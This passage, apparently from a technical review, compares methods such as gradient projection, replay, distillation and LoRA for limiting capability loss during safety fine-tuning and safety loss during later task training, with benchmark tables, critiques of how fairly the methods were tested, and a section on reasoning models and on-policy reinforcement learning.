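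Sun and colleagues refresh the directions every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO. With 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128, this comes to about 8 refreshes over three passes of supervised fine-tuning and 16 over one pass of DPO.

### Protecting activations instead of losses

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose the protected directions from the model's activations. They run the original model on general text and collect the inputs to a layer as the columns of a matrix K. If the layer has weights W and training adds Δ, then

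(W + Δ) K = WK whenever ΔK = 0

The layer's output on that text then stays exactly the same, however large Δ is. If every trained layer meets its own version of this condition, each layer's input also stays the same, so the model's final output on the text doesn't change. In this ideal case, training steps can be any size and the directions never need to be recomputed.

K has one column for every token, so it is too large to work with directly. Niu and colleagues instead compute KKᵀ, a much smaller matrix whose eigenvalues measure how strongly inputs from general text lie along each direction. They keep only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005 and project each layer's gradient onto them. If general inputs all lay along (1, 0), a gradient row of (3, 4) would become (0, 4), as in the earlier example. The update would still change the output for a harmful prompt with input (0.6, 0.8).

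Real text uses nearly every direction at least slightly, so protecting only the directions used more than a cutoff amount preserves capability only approximately. A higher cutoff leaves safety training more directions to change but protects capability less.

Niu and colleagues combined the projection with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several responses to each prompt and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 scores them. Training used about 11,000 safety prompts, plus 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code to compute the projection. The results were:

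| Test | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| ASR, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

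The largest capability loss was 3 points, on Llama's AlpacaEval score. W-DOOR, a competing method, lowered attack success against Qwen on HarmBench to the same level but cut Qwen's GSM8K score to 57.9.

In an ablation, the same reinforcement learning without the projection or a KL penalty made the models safe but damaged their general ability. Adding a KL penalty instead of the projection protected that ability but made the models much less safe, because the penalty pulls them back toward a model that answered more harmful requests. Projection avoided most of the damage to general ability and most of the loss of safety. It was also faster than the penalty, taking 85 seconds per step for Llama instead of 108.

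The choice of reference text had little effect on Qwen's GSM8K score, which was 83.2 when the projection came from code alone and 82.9 when it came from mathematics alone. Text from different subjects may use many of the same input directions. None of the seven capability tests measures over-refusal, and general text gives little protection against it, because training can still change the weights along input directions that harmful and borderline prompts share but ordinary prompts hardly use.

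### What breaks the guarantee

OGPSA's guarantee holds only for very small steps. Suppose the reference loss is w₁ + 2w₂² and both weights start at zero. The gradient of this loss is then (1, 0), so projection removes the first component of the safety gradient (3, 4), leaving (0, 4). A step of size 0.1 moves w₂ to −0.4 and raises the reference loss by 0.32, although the first-order formula predicts no change.

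That step also changes the reference gradient to (1, −1.6). If the safety gradient is still (3, 4), a second step with the old projection raises the reference loss by another 0.96. Recomputing the projection before the second step cuts this increase to 0.12.

Stale directions caused a similar problem in Sun and colleagues' DPO experiments. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% on SimpleQA, a hard test of short factual questions, before safety training and 1.6% after ordinary DPO. With projection, it scored 3.4% when they refreshed the directions every 5 steps, but only 1.5% when they never refreshed them. Refreshing protects the model's current ability but does not restore what earlier steps damaged.

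The guarantee also covers only the average loss on the reference data. A step can leave that average unchanged while improving some answers and harming others, and it can damage abilities that the data doesn't cover. It is hard to tell from a dataset's subject which abilities it will protect. In supervised fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues found that general instructions alone did little for the SimpleQA score (1.2%, against 0.8% without projection). But 200 school mathematics problems restored it to 3.4%, about as well as factual questions did, and also raised scores on competition mathematics.

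The optimizer can also undo the projection. Sun and colleagues write their update as a plain gradient step, but Adam and AdamW, the usual optimizers for language models, divide each weight's gradient by an estimate of its recent size. Suppose the reference gradient is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. If Adam divides the first entry by 1 and the second by 2, the result is (1, −0.5), which is no longer perpendicular to the reference gradient.

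Projecting again after this rescaling gives (0.75, −0.75) and restores the first-order protection. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, also has to be projected. Niu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 but left it out of their proofs.

Projection cannot resolve a direct conflict between goals. If the safety gradient is (3, 0) and the reference gradient is (1, 0), projection removes the whole safety gradient and the model learns nothing. This would happen if the reference data contained helpful answers to the same requests the model is learning to refuse.

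Borderline prompts cause a milder version of the same conflict. If the gradient for answering them has a cosine similarity of −0.8 with the gradient for refusing harmful prompts, protecting those answers preserves 36% of the first-order safety gain. At −0.99, it preserves 2%. Leaving borderline prompts out of the reference data avoids this loss, but they are then unprotected, and the model may start refusing them.

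### Why projection still needs old data

A developer can train an adapter on safety data alone because the adapter's rank limit doesn't depend on which abilities the developer wants to keep. For projection, the developer also needs some examples of the old abilities, or a substitute for them, to identify which directions to avoid. The safety gradient alone doesn't show how a step would affect French or arithmetic.

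Replay can repair damage because it trains on such examples. Projection uses them only to decide which changes to block, and it needs fewer because it only has to estimate a few directions. In Sun and colleagues' DPO experiments, 50 examples per reference set protected SimpleQA performance as well as 200 did.

The methods also differ in training time and token use. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, ordinary supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes and used 4.0 million tokens. Projection took 2 hours 56 minutes and used 4.4 million tokens, while replaying 10,000 general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes and used 25.2 million tokens. OGPSA must keep its reference examples throughout training to refresh the directions. Niu and colleagues' method uses its examples once, before training, and then needs only the projection matrices.

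## Which family does best when they are compared directly?

Gradient projection did best in the broadest comparison of ways to protect capability during safety training. That ranking is uncertain because the experiment tested replay unfairly and didn't measure over-refusal. Methods that use stored safety examples did best in the broadest comparison of ways to protect safety during later task training. This ranking is more certain, but it comes from models that had just been through effective safety training.

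### Safety training that erodes capability

Sun and colleagues trained the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o mini. They compared plain fine-tuning with four remedies: averaging the weights from before and after training, LoRA, general-data replay, and their projection method, OGPSA. The table shows Qwen's results after supervised fine-tuning. The StrongREJECT scores come from prompts rewritten by two jailbreak methods and are reversed so that higher is safer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

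| Training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.83 | 64.33 | 3.33 | 34.18 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.48 | 57.30 | 0.79 | 34.18 |
| Weight averaging | 66.65 | 61.74 | 2.24 | 34.04 |
| LoRA | 95.54 | 51.39 | 0.67 | 32.83 |
| General-data replay | 70.38 | 53.42 | 3.47 | 23.57 |
| Projection | 87.37 | 63.03 | 3.61 | 34.68 |

On StrongREJECT and IFEval, projection dominates weight averaging, and both projection and plain fine-tuning dominate replay. LoRA, plain fine-tuning and projection are all on the Pareto front, because among these three, the safer models are worse at following instructions. The same three methods are on the front when the comparison uses the average of all four safety tests and the average of all six general tests. By those averages, projection recovers about 62% of the general ability lost in plain fine-tuning but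 scores 2.3 points lower on safety.

Sun and colleagues also ran the same comparison for DPO and for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, making six comparisons across the two models. On StrongREJECT and IFEval, projection is on the Pareto front in all six, plain fine-tuning and LoRA in four each, averaging in two and replay in one. Replay's one case was DPO on Llama, where the model followed instructions well but was barely safer than before training (57.3 against 56.6).

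Some of the margins are small, and the paper reports no error bars. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 60 has a standard error of about 2 points. On that benchmark, projection beats plain fine-tuning by 5.7 points after supervised fine-tuning of Qwen but by only 0.2 points, or one prompt, after DPO. The paper's main projection result for Qwen also seems to combine two runs. The StrongREJECT score and the score on HHH, a test of helpful, honest and harmless choices, match a run with 150 reference examples per set, while the SimpleQA score matches a run with 200. The runs differ much only on HHH (89.97 against 87.07), so combining them doesn't affect the ranking.

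Projection also held up in three further tests:

- An older projection method from continual learning, GPM, scored slightly lower than OGPSA on both StrongREJECT (86.66) and IFEval (61.92), and much lower on SimpleQA (1.06).
- On the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, plain fine-tuning cut IFEval from 22.6 to 17.2, while projection left it at 23.8 with almost the same StrongREJECT score.
- I-GCG, an attack that searches automatically for text that makes a model comply, succeeded 32% of the time after plain supervised fine-tuning and 26% with projection. After DPO the rates were 54% and 24%.

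The I-GCG test left out replay, averaging and LoRA, so it can't rank the families on refusal robustness.

### Did replay have a fair test?

Sun and colleagues tried only one replay mixture, 10,000 safety examples with 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers. The general examples were on average more than five times as long as the safety examples, so they made up about 84% of the tokens. The model still saw each refusal as often as in plain fine-tuning. But if the loss counts every answer token equally, the long general answers would have supplied most of the training signal in each batch. A 20-point drop in the StrongREJECT score fits the dilution prediction for a mixture with this much general data.

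Experiments on ordinary text suggest that replaying a few percent of old data gives most of the benefit. Here, general data would make up 5% of the tokens with only about 100 UltraFeedback examples instead of 10,000. OGPSA uses 400 reference examples. Replaying those same 400 would show whether projection makes better use of them, but the paper compares projection only with replaying the full 10,000.

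Replay was also at a disadvantage because Sun and colleagues used UltraFeedback's highest-rated answers, not answers from the model they were trying to preserve. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, replaying a dataset's answers left about three times as much forgetting as replaying the model's own. The UltraFeedback answers seem to have done damage themselves. Qwen's GPQA score, which plain fine-tuning left unchanged, fell by more than 10 points with replay, to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its IFEval score was also lower with replay than without it.

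Replay was not the clear winner in an earlier comparison that tested a wider range of doses. Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA on preferences while replaying between a quarter and four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Replay gave a better tradeoff than weight averaging on reading comprehension, but a worse one on common sense questions and translation. They suspect that even the largest replay set, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample. However, the lowest dose was already 20% of the mixture, so this comparison also didn't test doses of a few percent, where each increase should matter most. It measured alignment by reward, so it gives little information about refusals.

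Niu and colleagues report another poor result for mixed data. In Llama-3-8B, a DPO baseline labeled as a mixture raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 7.5% to 15.6%, while their projection method lowered it almost to zero. This is weak evidence against general-data replay, for two reasons. DPO on helpfulness preferences alone raised the rate to 57.3%, so the preference data probably included harmful answers marked as preferred, which a developer would leave out of a replay set. The projection method also used reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

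Sun and colleagues' test of LoRA is also questionable, because they trained the adapters with a learning rate of 0.0001, a hundred times higher than for full training. Adapters often need a higher rate, but the results after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO look like severe overtraining. Qwen had a perfect StrongREJECT score, but it answered no SimpleQA questions correctly and scored 29.4 on IFEval. Llama's IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 16.8. Its GPQA score fell to 10.3, far below what guessing would give, which suggests that it was refusing questions or had stopped giving usable answers. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adapters preserved most of the capability that full training destroyed.

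A fairer comparison would vary the strength of every method: the share of replayed tokens, the averaging weight, the adapter's learning rate and the number of protected directions. It would also stop plain fine-tuning at several points. This would give a curve of safety against capability for each method instead of a single point. At present, projection's lead over replay could be due to better-chosen settings.

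### The average gain and the missing over-refusal test

Sun and colleagues summarize each method with an average gain over the starting model. For each of ten tests they calculate

gain = (new score − starting score) / starting score

and then take the mean. Relative changes give great weight to tests where the starting score is low. Plain fine-tuning cut Qwen's SimpleQA score from 3.33% to 0.79%, a loss of 2.5 percentage points that counts as −76%. Its IFEval loss of 7 points counts as only −11%.

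That one test determines which method comes first:

| Training | Average gain, all ten tests | Average gain without SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.9% | 46.2% |
| Weight averaging | 21.9% | 28.0% |
| LoRA | 36.4% | 49.3% |
| General-data replay | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Projection | 39.1% | 42.5% |

If SimpleQA is excluded, LoRA and plain fine-tuning both do better than projection. Qwen did lose accuracy on SimpleQA, dropping from about 144 correct answers to 34 out of 4,326. But a model that answered so few questions correctly to begin with is a poor choice for testing factual memory, and a developer might reasonably care more about IFEval.

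WildChat, a set of toxic prompts from real conversations, has even more influence on the average. Qwen's refusal rate on it rose from 16.0% to 57.6% with projection, a relative gain of 260%, which accounts for two thirds of the method's total gain across the ten tests. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual scores.

None of the ten tests measures over-refusal. The list includes XSTest, but only its unsafe prompts, and both full and partial refusals count as successes. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all four safety tests. Even if it scored zero on all six general tests, its average gain for Qwen would be about 10.4%, higher than the 9.0% for replay.

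This omission matters for the ranking because the remedies might affect over-refusal differently. Projection based on general instructions and factual questions does little to preserve how the model responds to borderline prompts. LoRA's near-perfect safety scores could come partly from refusing too much, and so could plain fine-tuning's, because it trains only on refusals. Sun and colleagues have good evidence that projection limits capability loss, but their experiment can't show which model best distinguishes harmful prompts from borderline ones.

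### Later training that erodes safety

Alssum and colleagues tested the other case. They first trained the plain pretrained version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the safe model on one of three tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST2), or writing Python code. The remedies were:

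- **Dark experience replay (DER).** This is output distillation on stored safety examples, equal in number to 5% of the task data.
- **Refresh.** This replays stored refusals and adds a small "unlearning" step before each update, meant to prevent the model from memorizing old examples too closely.
- **A-GEM.** This is a form of gradient projection that changes a task update only when it would raise the loss on stored safety examples.
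- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC).** This penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for safety.
- **Learning without forgetting (LwF).** In this version, the penalty falls on changes in the model's final internal representations of the new task's examples.
- **MagMax.** For each weight, this merging method compares the change after safety training with the change after task training, both measured from the pretrained model, and keeps the larger one.

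The next table gives the results with clean task data. The attack success rates are averages over three sets of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Training | ASR, math | Math score | ASR, sentiment | Sentiment score | ASR, code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8 | 6.2% | 95.4 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.7% | 94.4 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
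| Refresh | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.2% | 87.3 | 0.0% | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6 | 1.6% | 95.4 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8 | 1.6% | 92.2 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4 | 2.1% | 94.5 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8 | 2.2% | 90.4 | 9.3% | 14.6 |

The three methods that keep safety examples were the safest on every task. This is the clearest evidence from either comparison because the differences are large and consistent. EWC left attack success at 44.8% after mathematics training, and it lost more than half of the coding score after code training. After mathematics training, MagMax was safer than EWC but less safe than the methods that keep examples, and it also learned code poorly.

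The choice among the three leading methods is much less clear. Alssum and colleagues recommend DER, but Refresh was slightly safer with the same mathematics score, and both Refresh and A-GEM did at least as well on code. With 500 mathematics problems, a score near 22 has a standard error of almost 2 points, so small differences in the task scores don't show which method is better. Refresh lost 8 points on sentiment, however, while A-GEM kept the full sentiment and code scores and was arguably the best overall on clean data.

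Every run, including plain fine-tuning, used rank-8 LoRA adapters, so the 66.0% attack success rate after mathematics training shows that a low-rank update can still remove a model's refusals. Isolation, which had some success at preserving general abilities during safety training, failed to preserve safety during mathematics training here.

### Harmful examples in the task data

Alssum and colleagues also replaced 10% of the task data with harmful prompts and answers from BeaverTails. Plain fine-tuning then led to attack success rates of 77% to 87%. With A-GEM, the rates rose to 16.6% for mathematics, 15.0% for sentiment and 6.8% for code. Unlike replay, A-GEM never trains on the safety examples, so it can't repair damage it fails to prevent.

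The next table compares the more successful methods on mathematics as the share of harmful data increases. Lisa is an existing defense that alternates between safety and task data. The over-refusal rate is for 10% harmful data and is the average across XSTest and two versions of OR-Bench.

| Training | ASR, clean | ASR, 10% harmful | ASR, 20% harmful | ASR, 30% harmful | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
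| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| Lisa | 0.0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 3.0% |

LwF appears to have an excellent tradeoff at 10% but to collapse at 20%. Alssum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difficulty of distilling on data very different from the teacher's training data. A simpler possibility is that the signal from the harmful answers eventually outweighs the penalty.

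The result at 10% may be unreliable, however. LwF's attack success rates are identical in the clean and contaminated tables for all three tasks, at 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%. Its mathematics and sentiment scores are identical too, and only the code score differs. Separate training runs on different data would be unlikely to agree so closely, so some numbers may have been copied from one table to the other. A third table gives 2.8% for the clean mathematics run. If the clean results appear in both tables by mistake, LwF may begin to fail well below 20% contamination, and its low over-refusal rate would also need checking.

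LwF also worked less well on other models. After mathematics training, Mistral-7B had an attack success rate of 12.5% and a mathematics score of 36.6 with LwF, compared with 7.1% and 48.2 with DER. Plain fine-tuning reached a mathematics score of 49.8. A penalty strong enough to protect Mistral's refusals evidently also prevented much of the new learning. This may explain why LwF did so much better here than the KL penalty on task prompts did in the experiments by Bach and colleagues. That KL penalty hardly protected safety but left the models freer to learn.

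DER was more reliable, but it increased over-refusal. After plain fine-tuning on contaminated data, the model refused about 1% of borderline prompts, compared with 9% to 16% with DER, depending on the task. The lower rate isn't a strength, because the plainly fine-tuned model answered almost everything. The paper doesn't give the safe model's over-refusal rate before task training, so it's unclear whether distillation preserved refusals that the model already gave or added new ones.

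DER needed few stored safety examples. Cutting them from 250 to 50 raised attack success on contaminated mathematics data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Safe LoRA, which needs no examples, left the rate at 24.4% for mathematics, 35.5% for code and 72.4% for sentiment. Its protection also varied widely between models and threshold settings in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests.

### Why the same distillation method gave different results

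Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used output distillation on stored safety prompts, but Mistral answered nearly half of the harmful requests afterward. Their result differs from that of Alssum and colleagues mainly because they used Mistral's ordinary chat version as the teacher, which already answered about as many. Alssum and colleagues used a model that had just finished safety training, and took the stored prompts from the same kind of data as that training. Llama-3 and Gemma, which rarely answered harmful requests to begin with, stayed about as safe after distillation.

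With a safe teacher, distillation may even protect refusals better than supervised replay. Alssum and colleagues compared the distillation method DER with SafeInstr, Bianchi and colleagues' method of mixing safety examples into the task data. With 10% harmful data, SafeInstr's attack success rates were 5.8% for mathematics, 6.4% for sentiment and 7.2% for code, while DER's were 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found the opposite order. The extra information in the logits may make each stored example more useful when the teacher's behavior is worth preserving.

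### Do results carry over from one case to the other?

Neither main comparison tested its methods in the other direction, and a study with simpler tasks suggests that the direction matters. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained pretrained Llama-2-7B on one safety task and one capability task, in both orders. The capability tasks were three sets of science or common sense questions. The safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements (ToxiGen), answering questions without relying on social stereotypes (BBQ), and responding gracefully after someone objects to an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). Each dataset had 2,261 examples, and each result is an average of three runs.

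In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the first task when that was the safety task than when it was the capability task. Accuracy on the first task fell by an average of 17.9 percentage points when the safety task came first and 3.8 points when the capability task did. The drops varied widely. After training on the same set of common sense questions, accuracy fell by 46.9 points on BBQ but by 0.8 points on SaFeRDialogues.

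Ung and colleagues link the difference to the shape of the loss around the weights reached after the first task. If training ended near a low point, a later change in the weights, δ, raises the old loss by approximately

½ δᵀHδ ≤ ½ ρ |δ|²

where H describes the curvature of the old loss and ρ is its greatest curvature in any direction. For the same amount of movement, a tenfold increase in ρ allows ten times as much damage. ToxiGen and BBQ ended at much sharper low points than the capability tasks, and SaFeRDialogues did not. Sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, although that figure rests on only six tasks.

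These tasks are a poor substitute for refusal. In two of the three safety tasks, the model chose from fixed answers, so confusion about format may have caused part of the loss. After learning yes-or-no common sense questions, it classified toxic statements correctly only 53% of the time, close to guessing. The capability tasks also tested narrow skills that the model had just practiced, whereas a developer who teaches refusals wants to preserve everything the model learned in pretraining. The experiment therefore can't show that safety is always more fragile than capability.

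A method's ranking may not carry over between preserving safety and preserving general abilities, for two reasons. The old behavior may be much more sensitive to change in one case than in the other, so a penalty strong enough for one may be too weak for the other. Narrow behavior is also easier to replay. When Ung and colleagues added a third stage of training on 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, safety accuracy returned almost to its original level. A similar number of general examples could not cover the range of abilities that safety training might damage. This may be part of why small amounts of replay worked so well for Alssum and colleagues.

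A good average can also hide uneven losses. In the run where toxicity recognition fell by 38 points overall, it fell by about 48 points for statements about Muslims, the group with the largest loss after all three capability tasks. A developer comparing remedies should check refusals by type of harm as well as the overall attack success rate.

The following table compares the families, with separate rows where methods in the same family need different data or fail in different ways.

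| Method | Data needed | Added cost | What it protects | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-data replay | Varied ordinary prompts, preferably with the model's own answers | Grows with the dose; 10,000 long examples made training take 2.2 times as long | Abilities that the examples cover | Large doses weaken refusals, and borrowed answers can reduce capability |
| Safety replay with chosen answers | Usually a few hundred refusals and answered borderline prompts | Small, since most studies add 1–10% more examples | Refusals, including some the old model lacked | Over-refusal; badly chosen answers make the model less safe |
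| Safety replay with output distillation | Stored safety prompts and the old model's logits | Small, plus computing and storing the logits | The old model's behavior on similar prompts | Preserves an unsafe or over-cautious teacher's faults |
| Penalty on important weights (EWC) | Old examples once, to estimate importance | Storing the old weights and an importance value for each | Weights that mattered before the new training | Left ASR at 44.8% after mathematics and greatly reduced learning of code |
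| Penalty on new-task prompts (LwF, KL) | None from the old task | Running a frozen copy of the model during training | Old responses to prompts like the new ones | Can miss refusals or restrict learning; LwF collapsed with 20% harmful data |
| Weight averaging | Only the old weights | Almost none | General ability, by undoing part of the update | Also undoes part of the safety training |
| LoRA | None | Usually less than full training | Complex abilities, when the new behavior is simple | Large capability losses in some runs; did not protect refusals during task training |
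| Gradient projection | Tens to hundreds of examples of the old behavior | About 60% more training time for OGPSA | Average performance on those examples, for small steps | Leaves other abilities exposed; A-GEM weakened when task data included harmful examples |

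## Do reasoning models and reinforcement learning change the tradeoff?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and training them on short refusals can severely damage their reasoning. Some lost at least half of their reasoning accuracy after training on 1,000 refusals. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own responses, does much less damage to old abilities when the new task is ordinary. The evidence that this also holds for safety training is weaker, because the main studies changed several things at once.

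### Why short refusals may do more damage

A refusal dataset for reasoning models may contain only a few words of thinking before each refusal. Training on it makes the model more likely to stop thinking early, and this can spread from harmful requests to other prompts.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of stopping its reasoning after each sentence. It will complete a 60-sentence solution to a mathematics problem about 55% of the time. If training raises the chance of stopping to 5%, it will complete the solution only about 5% of the time. The same change affects a model that normally answers in a paragraph much less.

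### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) divided the making of a safe reasoning model into two stages. Reasoning training turns a chat model into a reasoning model, and safety training then teaches it to refuse. They ran only the second stage, starting from three finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built from the same Qwen chat model. They trained all the weights of each model with five passes of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful prompts.

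They compared two datasets. DirectRefusal gives every prompt the same short thinking text and an immediate refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning written by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table shows accuracy on GPQA (the graduate-level science test) and attack success rates on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts.

| Stage | s1.1, GPQA | s1.1, ASR | DeepSeek, GPQA | DeepSeek, ASR | LIMO, GPQA | LIMO, ASR |
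|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.4 | 16.7% | 40.4 | 16.7% | 40.4 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 58.6 | 60.4% | 55.6 | 50.7% | 49.5 | 29.5% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 35.4 | 0.8% | 40.4 | 6.3% | 34.8 | 1.2% |
| Then SafeChain | 51.5 | 30.8% | 54.5 | 42.1% | 41.4 | 30.5% |

Losses occurred in both directions. Reasoning training made all three models less safe, and safety training then made them worse at reasoning.

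DirectRefusal lowered s1.1's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4 to 32.5, below the 40.8 that the original chat model scored before reasoning training. These scores don't show whether the model reasoned badly, stopped too soon or refused to answer.

Training on SafeChain harmed the models less than training on the other dataset, but it also improved their safety less. LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA without becoming any safer. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain suited it because a related model wrote the data. But the two datasets also differ in length and variety, so we can't tell from this comparison which property mattered.

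### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the data's source more directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Their method, DGR, has the model that will be trained restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, DGR uses the original text instead.

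The model s1.1-7B was trained on the original and rewritten versions of three datasets. Before this training, its average score on four reasoning tests was 57.8, and 38.3% of its responses on three safety tests were safe.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe responses, original data | Safe responses, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
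| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting prevented about three quarters of the reasoning loss from DirectRefusal but lowered safety by 3 points. The pattern was similar for a 32-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning average fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original DirectRefusal data but only to 60.1 with the rewritten data.

These results support the prediction that the source of the data matters, and extend it from replayed examples to the new safety examples, which the model rewrote here. However, rewriting DirectRefusal's fixed template also makes the text more varied and probably longer. Rewriting STAR-1, which already contains careful reasoning about each request, gained only 3.4 points. This suggests that much of the benefit for DirectRefusal came from replacing its short, repetitive text, unless STAR-1 already resembled the model's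 own writing. A better control would have a different model rewrite the same examples to the same length.

Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. As that share rose from zero to 100%, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became more like the original model's. This is good evidence that rewriting helps, but it is confounded in the same way, because a larger share of rewritten examples also means fewer copies of the template.

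With low-rank adapters, training on the rewritten data made the model 98.7% safe and raised its average reasoning score slightly, to 59.2. The comparison run, which used the original data, is uninformative because its scores matched the untrained model's on all three safety tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman had already preserved reasoning by using adapters without rewriting the data.

Over-refusal remained a problem with the original datasets. The starting model answered all of XSTest's safe prompts, but it answered only about half after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1. After training on R1-ACT, which includes harmless prompts, it answered 81.2%. When it was trained on just ten harmful examples from R1-ACT, 88.4% of its responses were safe, but it answered only 43.8% of the safe XSTest prompts. A model can therefore learn to refuse from very few examples without learning when it should.

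### How on-policy training works

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on fixed responses, while on-policy training samples new responses from the model as it learns. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request helpfully 80% of the time, refuses with an explanation 15% of the time, and gives a bare refusal 5% of the time. If both kinds of refusal earn a reward of 1 and the helpful answer earns 0, the smallest change that always earns the reward keeps the refusals in their old 3:1 ratio, at 75% and 25%. Supervised training on bare refusals instead pushes the model toward 100% bare refusals, which it rarely wrote before.

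The KL divergence shows the difference. For any new set of probabilities, q, that produces only rewarded responses,

KL(q ‖ p_old) = KL(q ‖ p_rewarded) + log(1/P)

p_rewarded is the old model's distribution restricted to rewarded responses, and P is the total probability of those responses under the old model. The first term on the right is zero only when q equals p_rewarded, so that solution is the closest to the old model by this measure. In the example, the divergence is log(1/0.20) = 1.6 for the 75:25 mixture and log(1/0.05) = 3.0 for bare refusals alone.

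*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on-policy reinforcement learning favors the solution closest to the original model. It proves this for an idealized set of possible models, but neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions.

### Does divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better, even without a KL penalty.

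They propose that the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task predicts forgetting. If so, a developer could estimate forgetting without any data from old tasks. They tested this most thoroughly on a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones after learning to recognize clothing. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for weight changes scaled by Fisher information, which EWC uses to measure each weight's importance. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71%.

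Two other experiments suggest that the distribution the model learns matters more than the algorithm. In the small network, supervised training on the closest possible correct labels led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, reinforcement learning kept its advantage even when it used only correct samples, which made it equivalent to supervised training on the model's latest correct answers.

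Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They measured forgetting with tests of other tasks, including two safety benchmarks. The table shows the average drop on those tests in percentage points, and negative numbers are improvements. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

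| Model and training | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 27.8 | 38.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 3.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 5.6 | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty was not the main cause of the low forgetting.

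The supervised answers came from a larger Llama model, but using the starting model's own correct answers did not prevent forgetting either. Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama on its own answers to general knowledge questions lowered its other scores by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points for the larger model's answers. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. The prediction about data sources is therefore limited, because answers that matched the model at the start may not match it after training has changed it. Replaying self-generated answers to ordinary instructions is a different case, because those answers are meant to keep the model near its starting point.

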